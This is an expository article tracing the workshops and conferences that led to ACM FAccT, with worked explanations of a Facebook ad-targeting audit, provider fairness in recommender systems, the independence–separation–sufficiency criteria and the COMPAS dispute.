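# AIES, FATREC, DAT and the NIPS 2017 fairness tutorial: the venues around FAT/ML and FAccT

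## From the FAT/ML workshops to the FAccT conference

Research on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms deals with computer systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets credit, insurance or parole. Researchers ask whether such a system treats some groups worse than others, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how people outside the organisation that runs it can find out what it does. These questions involve computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences.

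The field's main conference is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT. It first met in February 2018 under the name FAT*. Its closest predecessor was FAT/ML, a series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that began in 2014.

Several venues related to these two appeared between 2016 and 2018. DAT, a workshop held in 2016, was for people who test deployed systems from outside. FATREC, which began in 2017, covered recommender systems, the software that picks which film or product to show someone. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, the founders of FAT/ML, taught a tutorial on fairness at the machine-learning conference NIPS in December 2017. AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, started in 2018 and covered the ethical and social questions of AI in general.

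### Workshops, tutorials and archival conferences

A workshop in computer science is a small meeting, often lasting one day and attached to a larger conference, where people present short papers and early work. The 2015 FAT/ML call for papers, which the blog Podatkovje (2015) reposted, is typical. Papers could be up to four pages plus references, and the organisers described the proceedings as non-archival, so contributors could still publish the same work in a journal or at a conference.

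In a tutorial, one or more experts teach an audience what is already known instead of presenting new results. The FAT* organisers excluded survey papers from their 2020 programme and suggested in the ACM FAccT call that survey authors propose tutorials instead.

An archival conference publishes full papers after peer review, and those papers then count as published. In its call for the 2027 conference, ACM FAccT describes peer-reviewed proceedings in computer science as "of equivalent rigor as journal publications".

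Legal scholars and sociologists, by contrast, publish mainly in journals and law reviews, which usually do not accept papers that have already appeared in full elsewhere. Publishing at an archival conference can therefore prevent them from publishing the same paper in a journal. A paper presented at a workshop can still be submitted to a journal, but the workshop does not give them a formal publication.

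From its first call for papers, FAT* let authors submit a paper as archival or non-archival. An accepted non-archival paper was presented at the conference like any other, but only its abstract appeared in the proceedings. Both kinds had to meet the same standard, and the chairs did not tell reviewers which kind they were reading. danah boyd, who co-chaired the track for law, policy and social science, called the non-archival option "key for submitting your paper to journals" when announcing the conference to a mailing list of internet researchers.

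Under ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2023), non-archival papers may not compete directly with archival ones for the same award, because the public can read only the archival ones in full. Most authors have historically chosen the archival option, according to the 2027 call. The arrangement has therefore mattered mainly to a minority, though an interdisciplinary conference most needs to attract that group.

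### FAT/ML, from December 2014

Hardt and Barocas held the first FAT/ML workshop in Montréal on 12 December 2014, at NIPS (now NeurIPS). The NeurIPS abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a response to a White House report on big data from earlier that year. In the report, the White House had warned that automated decisions could have discriminatory effects even where nobody intended them, and had asked for more technical expertise to prevent this.

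The organisers turned that request into questions for machine-learning researchers:

- How can a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) stay accurate while shedding discriminatory bias, and what would a meaningful formal definition of fairness be?
- How can one design classifiers that are both expressive and easy to interpret?
- Does a classifier remain accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on?
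- Are there practical ways to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy?

The fullest account of the day is *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel. Michael Tschantz presented experiments he had done with Anupam Datta, which used fresh browsers to simulate Google users. The simulated men saw far more ads about jobs paying over $200,000 than the simulated women did, though the ads were mostly for career coaching. O'Neil wondered how reliable such a finding could be, since Google constantly changes its system and the same test might give a different result an hour later.

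Sorelle Friedler presented a method for removing group differences from a ranking by ranking people within their own group and using only the percentile. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same procedure to everyone. O'Neil noted that such records do not show that the procedure itself is fair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with policy makers and civil rights groups in Washington.

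The first workshop already covered outside testing, formal definitions, accountability mechanisms and policy. In the following years, some of these topics got their own meetings. FAT/ML met in New York on 18 November 2016 and, according to its *CALL FOR PAPERS*, did so alongside the Data Transparency Lab's conference.

Two more workshops followed in April 2017. One, in Perth, covered fairness, accountability and transparency in web services. FATWEB's *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* lists Fernando Diaz, Sara Hajian and Maarten de Rijke as its organisers. The other, in Valencia, covered ethics in natural language processing (NLP). Workshops are usually non-archival, but the Valencia organisers published formal proceedings, the *Proceedings of the First ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, edited by Hovy, Spruit and colleagues (2017).

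### The first FAT* conference

FAT* met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk, pronounced "star", is a wildcard in computing. Benthall (2018) explains in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that it indicated a wider scope than the earlier workshops, whose names ended in ML for machine learning or Rec for recommender systems.

The organizers expected more than 450 attendees and announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials in a press release of 30 January 2018 (ACM FAccT, 2018). The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology at Harvard, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook Research and H2O.ai provided funding.

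One of the two best-paper awards went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson for a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer. The other, an award for technical work "with an interdisciplinary lens", went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues for a case study of a risk-prediction tool that child protection services used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

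The chairs divided submissions into six tracks, each with its own specialists:

- theory and security
- statistics, machine learning, data mining, NLP and computer vision
- programming languages, databases and other systems, including recommender systems
- visualisation, human–computer interaction and user studies
- measurement and algorithm audits
- law, policy and social science

The proceedings give some sign of who used the non-archival option, for which the rules prescribed single-page entries. Two of the 17 papers in *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, edited by Friedler and Wilson (2018), are one page long. One, by Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, is about the legal right to an explanation, and the other, by Natasha Duarte and two colleagues, is about the limits of automated content analysis on social media. Both topics are close to law and policy.

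### Did FAT* build on the workshops?

The FAT* organisers wrote in their press release that the conference "builds on the success of" FAT/ML. They also named the workshops on recommender systems (FATREC), on ethics in NLP, and on data and algorithmic transparency (DAT), "among others". They credited FAT/ML with "over four years" of activity, but it had existed for a little over three.

ACM FAccT's committee list for 2018 supports the organisers' statement in the press release fairly well, and the link to FAT/ML is the strongest. Barocas was general chair. Friedler, who had spoken at the 2014 workshop, was one of two programme chairs. Her co-author Carlos Scheidegger and Tschantz's co-author Datta chaired tracks. Tschantz, Kroll, Robinson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another of Friedler's co-authors, sat on the 46-member programme committee. Hardt is not on the list, but he co-chaired the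 statistics and machine learning track a year later.

People from the smaller workshops also served as track co-chairs and programme committee members. Michael Ekstrand, who organised FATREC with Amit Sharma, co-chaired the track that covered recommender systems. Sharma was on the programme committee, as was Toshihiro Kamishima, who later helped to run FATREC's successor. Arvind Narayanan of DAT co-chaired the track on measurement and audits, and Alan Mislove and Nikolaos Laoutaris, also of DAT, were committee members. Dirk Hovy, first editor of the Ethics in NLP proceedings, co-chaired the track that included NLP. His co-editor Michael Strube joined the committee, as did Hajian and de Rijke from the Perth workshop.

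The topics also carried over. Three of the 17 papers are about recommender systems, with Ekstrand, Kamishima and Robin Burke as first authors. Two more examine discrimination in online advertising, a standard subject for outside audits, and Mislove co-wrote one of them.

None of this amounts to a merger. The field was so small that the same few dozen people would probably have served on any new committee, even one unrelated to the workshops. The chairs acknowledged borrowing text for their call for papers from FAT/ML, the Perth workshop, Ethics in NLP and two established computer science conferences, but not from DAT or FATREC.

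The new conference did not immediately end the workshops either. FAT/ML announced a fifth edition for Stockholm in July 2018, five months after FAT*. FATREC, now called FAccTRec, met again that year, and FAccTRec (2025) reports eight editions up to 2025.

FAT* accepted papers that had already appeared at non-archival workshops, either unchanged or in longer form. So an author could try out an idea at FATREC or FAT/ML and then publish it at FAT*, which would have been much harder if the workshops had been archival.

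| Venue | Dates | Form |
|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML | First held December 2014, Montréal; fifth edition July 2018, Stockholm | Workshop, non-archival |
| DAT | November 2016, New York | Workshop |
| FAT workshop on the Web | April 2017, Perth | Workshop, non-archival |
| Ethics in NLP | April 2017, Valencia | Workshop with published proceedings |
| FATREC, later FAccTRec | First held 2017, Como; eighth edition 2025, Prague | Workshop, non-archival |
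| Barocas–Hardt tutorial | December 2017, at NIPS | Tutorial |
| AIES | Since 2018 | Conference |
| FAT*, later FAccT | First held February 2018, New York; ninth edition June 2026, Montréal | Conference, archival or non-archival |

### From FAT* to FAccT

FAT* was independent in its first year and published its papers in a machine-learning series, the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. By January 2019 the ACM had become its partner and publisher. That month the conference's leaders adopted a strategic plan to make it a "top-tier publication venue" and a home for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines (ACM FAccT, 2019). The plan describes a "big tent" of topics and methods but excludes work on purely hypothetical problems, an exclusion that remains in the 2027 call.

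The organisers told participants at the 2019 conference that the name would change. The by-laws and the strategic plan date the change to 25 January 2020, but according to a historical note on ACM FAccT's page for the 2019 committees, it came "immediately following the 2020 conference", which the computer science bibliography dblp dates to 27–30 January. The conference used the name FAT* up to and including its 2020 meeting in Barcelona.

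The conference has grown since its first programme of 17 papers. Authors submitted 985 papers for the 2026 meeting in Montréal, up from 812 the year before, and the chairs accepted 325, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Authors can still choose the non-archival route, which lets them keep their own discipline's citation style, such as the Bluebook format that American lawyers use.

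### The FAccT Network

The eighth goal in the strategic plan was to "avoid being an island", meaning that other parts of computer science should engage with FAccT's work, and FAccT with theirs. The FAccT Network, which replaced a page of links to related workshops and projects, fits that goal and is the closest thing FAccT has to a formal tie with outside workshops. ACM FAccT named Ekstrand and Karen Levy, a Cornell researcher, as the network's co-chairs.

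The organisers of a workshop, journal special issue or similar event can apply to join. ACM FAccT's Network page sets four conditions:

- The event must engage centrally with FAccT topics.
- It must have an open call for participation, so a meeting for invited guests does not qualify.
- It must adopt a code of conduct.
- Its organisers must circulate a summary or report afterwards, for which a short blog post is enough.

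In return, FAccT publicises the event on its website, on social media and in a monthly email digest, and helps draw attention to the resulting report. Members may also describe themselves as associated with FAccT. The listed benefits do not include money, peer review or a place in the proceedings, so a member workshop remains as independent as before.

It is unclear how active the Network still is, or whether it has admitted any event in 2026. Its page was still open for applications in August 2026. But the page gave the digest's mailing list as FAT-ANNOUNCE, which uses the old name, although ACM FAccT's home page had listed facct-announce by June. ACM FAccT's governance page that month had sections for the executive committee and for the strategy and sponsorship chairs, but none for the Network.

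## Two specialist workshops: DAT on outside audits and FATREC on recommender systems

DAT served outside auditors, and FATREC served recommender-system specialists, who already had their own conference, ACM RecSys. Neither group was FAT/ML's main audience.

### DAT and the case for studying systems from outside

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University organised DAT. Narayanan explained the reasons for it in *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that FAT/ML sought to develop machine-learning techniques that developers could use to make their systems fairer and more accountable, while DAT would analyse existing systems, typically "from the outside". He considered the two goals complementary.

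Developers have the data and can calculate a system's error rates for each group directly, but outside auditors have to create accounts or send queries, compare what comes back, and rule out other explanations for any difference. Cathy O'Neil raised doubts of this kind about the Google ads experiment. Narayanan argued that the methodological problems called for expertise from several disciplines. The programme committee included specialists in internet measurement, privacy and security, computer systems, human–computer interaction, law and media studies.

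DAT took place at New York University on 19 November 2016, the day after FAT/ML. The organisers had first announced Columbia University as the venue, and Solon Barocas was one of two people who helped them find the new one. According to Princeton CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, they accepted 15 papers, more than planned, although they had announced the workshop only about six weeks before the deadline. Some of the papers had already appeared elsewhere.

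Narayanan disliked the usual conference format, in which each speaker "mumbles through their slides while the audience is a sea of laptops". He and Mislove grouped the papers into five themed panels. Authors were to present briefly, and one or two commenters who had read the papers beforehand would then lead a discussion. The workshop was non-archival, and Narayanan hoped the discussions would help authors improve their papers.

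Telefónica, Mozilla, MIT and the Open Data Institute set up the Data Transparency Lab to support research on how online services use personal data. The lab's conference ran alongside the two workshops. Think Big's *300,000 euro funding, 6 projects* reports that each of the lab's first six grants was worth 50,000 euros and was meant to support a lead researcher and at least one doctoral student or postdoc for about a year. According to Telefónica, Sheriff, a tool associated with the lab, detects whether an online shop changes its prices according to the visitor's IP address.

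Narayanan thought the lab's conference shared many of DAT's goals but was not academic. The two groups overlapped. Narayanan named Nikolaos Laoutaris of Telefónica as a partner in building the DAT community. Laoutaris also chaired the lab's grant committee with Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, according to Telefónica's *Data Transparency Lab Call For Proposals*.

Narayanan called the 2016 DAT meeting the "first edition" and promised to nurture the community for several years. There appears to be no record of a second edition, but by February 2018 audit researchers could submit to a FAT* track for audit work.

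### An audit of Facebook's advertising tools

*Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018), presented at the first FAT* conference, is a good example of the research that DAT promoted. It examined how an advertiser on Facebook could include or exclude people by race, sex or another sensitive attribute. Mislove and Gummadi were among its nine authors.

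In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that Facebook advertisers could exclude people by "ethnic affinity", the company's label for a user's interest in content about an ethnic community. Facebook then banned its use in ads for housing, jobs and financial services. Speicher and colleagues asked whether such a ban was enough.

They first needed a way to measure discrimination. An advertiser's intentions are hard to observe, and a careless advertiser can do as much harm as a malicious one. Checking for forbidden labels is also unreliable if other labels select the same people. The researchers therefore looked only at who ended up in the target audience. They defined a representation ratio:

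**representation ratio = (share of relevant people with the attribute who are in the audience) ÷ (share of relevant people without it who are in the audience)**

The relevant people are those who might find the ad useful. Suppose an advertiser targets 10% of the relevant women and 20% of the relevant men. The ratio for women is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Disparity is the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, so here it is 2. The researchers suggested treating a disparity above 1.25 as discriminatory. This matches the "80% rule" for disparate impact, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. They assumed that the relevant people had the same make-up as the general population.

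They then tested three ways of choosing an audience. The first was to upload a list of names and contact details, which Facebook matches to its users' accounts. The researchers downloaded 7.5 million public voter records from North Carolina, which state each voter's race, sex and age. For each group, they drew 10,000 voters at random and uploaded their names, phone numbers and places of residence, but not their race, sex or age. Facebook's advertising interface estimated how many of these people an ad could reach. The researchers then narrowed the audience to users whom Facebook placed in the group and compared the two estimates.

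| Group uploaded | Share of all voters in the file | Reachable users out of 10,000 | Share of those whom Facebook placed in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.8% | 7,000 | 91.4% |
| Men | 45.5% | 6,500 | 81.5% |
| White | 70.1% | 6,800 | 83.8% |
| Black | 22.4% | 6,300 | 82.5% |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 5,900 | 50.8% |
| Asian | 1.0% | 6,600 | 28.8% |

The low figure for Asian voters may be due more to Facebook's data than to the method. Facebook offered no category for race, so the researchers used ethnic affinity as a stand-in. Even so, 28.8% is far above the group's 1% share of the voter file.

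The second method was to choose users by their recorded characteristics. Facebook listed more than 1,100 of these for American users, and the researchers measured how common each was among voters of different races. The ratio for Black voters was 7.06 for "African American affinity" and 6.44 for "very liberal" politics. An advertiser who could not use the first label could get almost the same skew from the second.

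Advertisers could also choose from hundreds of thousands of more specific interests. The researchers collected nearly 240,000 of these by starting from news outlets and following Facebook's suggestions. Among users interested in BlackNews.com, 89% had African American affinity, compared with 16% of American users overall. The suggestions could also lead an advertiser to increasingly skewed audiences. The researchers started with "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and after six suggestions reached "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

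In the third method, an advertiser gives Facebook a small source audience and asks for a "look-alike audience" of similar users. The researchers uploaded groups of 10,000 voters and requested the most similar 2% of the American population, then the next 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each band held about 4.2 million people. When the source audience consisted of African Americans, users with African American affinity were 5.52 times as common in it as in the whole country. They were still 5.24 times as common in the closest band and 5.06 times as common in the next. Across four ethnic groups, only one look-alike audience had a disparity below 1.25.

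Responsibility is harder to assign for look-alike audiences because Facebook's software picks the people. An advertiser whose existing customers are mostly white could unintentionally produce a skewed audience. Speicher and colleagues suggested that Facebook might therefore need to take responsibility for the result. They also suggested that the same tool could help correct the skew by adding similar users from under-represented groups.

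The researchers never placed an ad, so they measured whom advertisers could target, not whom advertisers had excluded or who would have seen the ads. Their figures are based on Facebook's own estimates and on voters from one state. But they found several workable ways around a ban on a few labels, and even one would be enough to support their main conclusion that such a ban is inadequate.

### FATREC and its founding questions

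Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University and Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research held the first FATREC on 31 August 2017, at RecSys in Como. In the abstract of *FATREC Workshop on Responsible Recommendation Proceedings* (2017), they described the workshop as "in the spirit of" FAT/ML and DAT. They wanted to bring the same conversation to RecSys and get its community to think about building and studying recommender systems responsibly. FAccTRec's *Committee* page lists Barocas, Gummadi and Suresh Venkatasubramanian among the reviewers.

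The topics went well beyond discrimination. A copy of the call on the listing site aconf includes clickbait, "filter bubbles", the ethics of experimenting on users, and conflicts between the interests of users and those of a system's owner. In *2nd FATREC Workshop*, Kamishima, Schwab and Ekstrand (2018) posed more basic questions for the second workshop. They asked what fairness might mean for a recommender and how to measure unfairness. They also asked to whom a recommender's operators should be accountable, what harms that accountability should prevent, and what the benefits and possible drawbacks of transparency are.

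*Workshop on fairness and ethics in recommendation systems*, a post on the blog of the consultancy IntoTheMinds, is a first-hand account by a member of the 2017 committee. FATREC was the first workshop of its kind at RecSys, which was usually very technical. The author concluded that the community needed a better definition of fairness, because the strength of each argument depended so much on the setting. A poor music recommendation wastes a few seconds of the listener's time, while a one-sided selection of news can do more harm, especially if readers do not know that an algorithm chose it.

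The papers were just as varied. Some dealt with explanations for news rankings, others with the amount of personal data a recommender needs or with task recommendation on crowdsourcing platforms. Several were about fairness and considered how a recommender affects both the people who receive its suggestions and the people whose goods, jobs or homes it suggests, a problem that is less visible in credit or parole decisions.

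### Fairness to users and fairness to providers

*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017), a poster at that year's FAT/ML workshop, gives two reasons why fairness methods for classifiers do not carry over directly to recommender systems.

One is personalisation. Nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants it, but people want different films and even different jobs. Suppose a job site shows men better-paid openings than it shows equally qualified women because men click on such openings more often. The site is following each user's behaviour, and some users may prefer a shorter commute to a higher salary. To show men and women comparable salaries, its operator must decide that salary matters and partly override personal preference.

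A recommender often arranges a deal between two parties. Burke distinguished fairness to consumers, who receive recommendations, from fairness to providers, who supply the items. A bank that recommends its own credit cards has only consumers. Kiva, a site where people lend money interest-free to small entrepreneurs, would mainly need to be fair to the entrepreneurs, who are its providers, since the lenders are in effect donors. A rental site may need both kinds of fairness, because both tenants and landlords can belong to disadvantaged groups.

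Providers can lose out even when users do not. In an invented example, four items are equally relevant to a user, two from providers in group A and two from providers in group B. The system has to rank them, and people pay less attention to items further down. A common formula sets the attention at rank *r* to 1/log₂(1 + *r*).

| Rank | Group | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.63 |
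| 3 | B | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.43 |

Group A receives 1.63 units of attention and group B receives 0.93, which is 36% of the total. Any other order would have been just as good for the user. If the system shows the same order to thousands of users, group B's providers lose a lot of business even though their items are no worse.

No order of these four items gives both groups equal attention, but if the system puts group A first for half the users and group B first for the other half, each group's attention averages 1.28. *Fair Sharing for Sharing Economy Platforms* (Chakraborty, Biega and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the first FATREC, uses the same idea. It proposed that platforms need not make every match between a customer and a provider fair, but that over time each provider should receive exposure in proportion to the relevance or usefulness of what it offers.

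*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) instead defines provider fairness as an equal chance of exposure for all providers. The two definitions agree when all items are equally relevant. If group A's items are twice as relevant as group B's, equal exposure still gives each group half of the attention, but proportional exposure gives group A two thirds. Group A gets 64% in the table, so that ranking would be unfair under equal exposure and nearly fair under proportional exposure. Proportional exposure seems more reasonable for users, who want relevant items. But it depends on the system's relevance scores, which may be biased, for instance if they come from past clicks on a ranking that favoured group A.

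*Recommendation Independence*, a 2018 FAT* paper by Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, instead requires a recommendation's outcome to be statistically independent of a sensitive feature. Researchers also apply this condition to classifiers. In a system that recommends job applicants, knowing an applicant's sex would not help predict how the system rates that applicant. Toshihiro Kamishima had already presented work on recommendation independence in the task of finding good items at the first FATREC.

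Earlier algorithms by the same researchers only equalised the average prediction for each value of the sensitive feature. This is not enough, as the four items show. In the order A, B, B, A, both groups have an average rank of 2.5, but group A gets 1.43 units of attention and group B gets 1.13. Full independence would require both groups to appear equally often at every rank, as they do when the system alternates between the two orders. But independence ignores relevance, so it would require the same result even if one group's items suited users better.

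Providers also have to wait for a suitable user to arrive. Burke suggested giving them an artificial currency to bid for places in users' recommendations. Half the total budget would go to the protected group and half to everyone else. With 10 protected providers, 90 others and 1,800 units, each protected provider would get 90 units and each of the others 10. The two groups would have equal purchasing power, but a provider in the larger group might well object to having a ninth of a protected competitor's budget.

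Making recommendations fairer to one side can make them less fair to the other. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) found that systems designed only to satisfy customers may distribute exposure unfairly among producers. Correcting this by promoting less relevant items would give some customers worse recommendations. Burke left open what happens when a platform combines methods for both sides, and researchers were slow to study the question. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the large majority of studies still considered only one side.

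### From FATREC to FAccTRec

The second FATREC met in Vancouver on 6 October 2018. The organisers held no workshop in 2019 and referred people to a related one in Paris. The workshop resumed in 2020 as FAccTRec, by then a member of the FAccT Network, and ran every year through 2025. The 2020 and 2021 workshops were online, and later ones took place in Seattle, Singapore, Bari and Prague with a remote option.

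The workshop has remained small. It accepted 13 of 16 submissions in 2020, according to FAccTRec's *Conference on Responsible Recommendation* (2020). It accepted 13 of 15 in 2024 and 8 of 9 in 2025, according to FAccTRec's *The 8th Workshop on Responsible Recommendation* (2025). The workshop lasted a full day in 2018 but only a morning in 2025. One of the 2025 themes was political opposition to social responsibility and the lower priority organisations give it, which may help explain the drop in submissions.

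The 2025 organisers listed a ninth edition for 2026 with a question mark. That edition is not among the 15 workshops in Mauro and Li (2026), in *[RecSys 2026] Joint Call for Workshop Papers*, and there appears to be no record of it elsewhere. ACM RecSys' *Workshops* page describes two other workshops with partly overlapping topics, one on sustainability and social good and another that welcomes ethical and societal approaches from outside computing.

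### Specialist workshops or one shared conference?

The main argument for specialist workshops is that they reach people who can change the systems. A recommender engineer may never attend a general fairness conference but can easily stay an extra day at RecSys. The discussion can also skip the basics, because attendees already know them. And specialists review the papers, whereas the chairs of a broad conference have to find suitable reviewers in many fields. ACM FAccT's 2026 programme chairs called a consistent review process across disciplines "an ongoing challenge".

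Small workshops, however, depend on a few volunteers and can easily stop. DAT seems to have met only once, and FAccTRec's future is uncertain. Such workshops can still last, and one on fairness in user modelling that Burke helped to organise reached its eighth edition in June 2026 (Mobasher, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026, *8th UMAP Workshop on Fairness in User Modeling, Adaptation, and Personalization*).

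A shared conference can connect work that specialists might keep apart. For example, the measure in the Facebook audit came from research on discrimination in hiring and housing, and lawyers and fairness researchers can judge whether it suits advertising. A shared conference also gives authors formal publication. But specialists may have to spend their time explaining background, and their own colleagues may not attend.

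FATREC's early history suggests that workshops and conferences work best together. *Balanced Neighborhoods for Fairness-Aware Collaborative Recommendation* appeared at the workshop in 2017. Six months later, the FAT* proceedings edited by Friedler and Wilson included a paper by Burke and two colleagues on balanced neighbourhoods and multi-sided fairness. FAccTRec's organisers later called the workshop a "launchpad" and named FAccT and RecSys among the venues where authors could take their work next. If only one of the two forms could continue, the conference would be the safer choice, because audit research could move to FAT* without DAT, while workshop papers need a later venue.

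## The Barocas–Hardt fairness tutorial at NIPS 2017

DAT and FATREC gathered specialists, but Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt wanted to reach machine-learning researchers in general and teach them to question their own methods. They gave their tutorial on 4 December 2017, the opening day of NIPS. *NIPS 2017 — Day 1 Highlights* (Ameisen, Regner and Karnowski, 2017) reports that a record of more than 8,000 people attended the conference.

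In their *NIPS 2017 Tutorial on Fairness in Machine Learning*, Barocas and Hardt looked at fairness from the perspectives of statistics, causality and measurement. In the abstract, they offered a "coherent toolkit" for examining machine learning critically and did not try to settle every question within one technical framework. That autumn, Hardt was teaching a full course at Berkeley that covered the same topics in the same order. On the course page, *CS 294* (2017), he recommended the tutorial as a two-hour introduction.

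Hardt also warned machine-learning researchers against "math snobbery". The lecturer Michael Guerzhoy lists three of Hardt's examples: doing technical work without understanding the social context, believing oneself more rigorous than social scientists, and justifying an approach by the mathematics it involves.

### How a model comes to discriminate

Classifiers are meant to tell people apart. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Fairness*, a 2019 lecture that adapts the tutorial and Hardt's course, gives Barocas's account of when this is wrong. He objects when the basis for telling people apart is unjustified, either because it has no bearing on the task or because it is morally irrelevant. American law singles out certain characteristics, such as race and sex, and certain areas of life. A slide by Barocas and Hardt that Eaton reproduces in *Fairness in ML* lists these areas as credit, education, employment,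 housing and public accommodation.

Aameri and Allin (2020), in *Intro to Fairness + Bias in Classification*, a lecture that credits the tutorial, list five causes of unintended discrimination, which they take from an article by Barocas and Andrew Selbst:

- The sample may be skewed. Police records, for example, contain only the crimes that came to the attention of the police.
- The examples may be tainted. If managers gave women unfairly low performance reviews, a model trained on those reviews will learn to do the same.
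- The recorded features may predict well for one group and badly for another.
- A small group may supply too few examples for the model to learn from.
- Other features may reveal the sensitive attribute. Use of the website Pinterest, for instance, is a weak clue to a person's sex.

Tainted examples are particularly hard to detect. In his 2019 slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas pointed out that the training data serve as the ground truth, so a model that copies their bias seems to perform well in standard tests.

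Deleting the sensitive attribute does not solve the problem, just as banning a few labels did not solve it on Facebook. A model can still predict the attribute accurately by combining many weak clues, such as Pinterest use.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The statistical part of the tutorial covered formal definitions of fairness. Suppose a lender decides who gets a loan, and let *A* be the applicant's group, *Y* whether the applicant would repay, and *C* the lender's decision. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

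- Independence, *C* ⊥ *A*: the lender accepts the same share of each group.
- Separation, *C* ⊥ *A* | *Y*: among people who would repay, the lender accepts the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default.
- Sufficiency, *Y* ⊥ *A* | *C*: among the people the lender accepts, the same share of each group repays, and likewise among those it rejects.

These names brought some order to a confusing literature. Three months before the tutorial, Hardt's lecture *Intro to observational fairness criteria* (2017) still used "demographic parity", "positive rate parity" and "predictive value parity" for roughly the same three ideas. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook that Barocas and Hardt later wrote with Arvind Narayanan, matches about twenty published criteria to the closest of the three. It also traces similar ideas to research on educational testing in the 1960s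 and 1970s.

An invented example shows how the criteria conflict. A lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The share who would repay (the base rate) is 50% in group a and 20% in group b. In both groups, the lender accepts 80% of those who would repay (the true positive rate) and 10% of those who would default (the false positive rate).

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
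| Would repay and get a loan | 400 | 160 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| Would default and get a loan | 50 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 45% | 24% |
| Precision (share of accepted applicants who repay) | 89% | 67% |

Separation holds because the lender makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. Independence fails because the acceptance rates differ, and sufficiency fails because a loan to someone in group b is much more likely to default.

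A cleverer lender could not avoid this. If *p* is a group's base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then:

**acceptance rate = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR)**

**precision = (TPR × *p*) ÷ (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))**

Separation requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so only the base rate *p* can differ between them. If it does, the first formula gives the groups different acceptance rates unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the decisions are unrelated to who will repay. The second formula gives them different precision unless TPR or FPR is zero. Hardt used the second formula in his September lecture to prove that separation and sufficiency conflict whenever base rates differ and the classifier makes mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova had already published a very similar argument, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues had published a related one for scores.

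Independence and sufficiency conflict for another reason. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among accepted and rejected applicants, weighted by the size of each set. If both groups had the same acceptance rate and the same two repayment rates, their base rates would be equal too. The textbook gives general proofs for all three pairs, but independence and separation can both hold if the outcome has more than two possible values.

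Each criterion has weaknesses. A company could satisfy independence by selecting carefully from one group and at random from the other, and the second group would build up a poor record. Independence also rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. Separation allows a perfect classifier and shows which group is harmed by mistakes, but it treats the recorded outcome as a measure of what people deserve. Ordinary training often satisfies sufficiency already, so requiring it may change very little.

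The choice has large practical effects. Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro had compared the options on American credit scores from 2003. *Causality and Fairness* (Lee, Nair and Xu, 2021), notes from a seminar that drew on the tutorial, reports that a single cut-off for everyone would give loans to about 75% of Asian applicants but only about 20% of Black applicants. The textbook reworks the comparison, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Under equal acceptance rates (independence), the false positive rate for Black applicants would be more than three times that for Asian applicants. Independence was also the least profitable of these options for the lender, followed by separation and then the single cut-off.

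### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and some American judges use its scores when deciding bail and sentences. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. In 2016 ProPublica journalists published an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They had checked which of these people were charged with a new crime within two years, as Craven and Page explain in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018).

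ProPublica found that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Aameri and Allin tested all three criteria on the data. Their error rates are lower than ProPublica's because they counted only defendants rated "High" as higher risk, whereas ProPublica also counted those with medium scores.

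| Criterion | Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Rated "High" | 28% | 11% |
| Separation | Rated "High", among those who did not reoffend | 16% | 5% |
| Sufficiency | Reoffended, among those rated "High" | about 70% | about 70% |

ProPublica objected that the score violated separation, and Northpointe argued that it satisfied sufficiency. Both were right about the numbers. Recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, so an imperfect score could not have satisfied both criteria.

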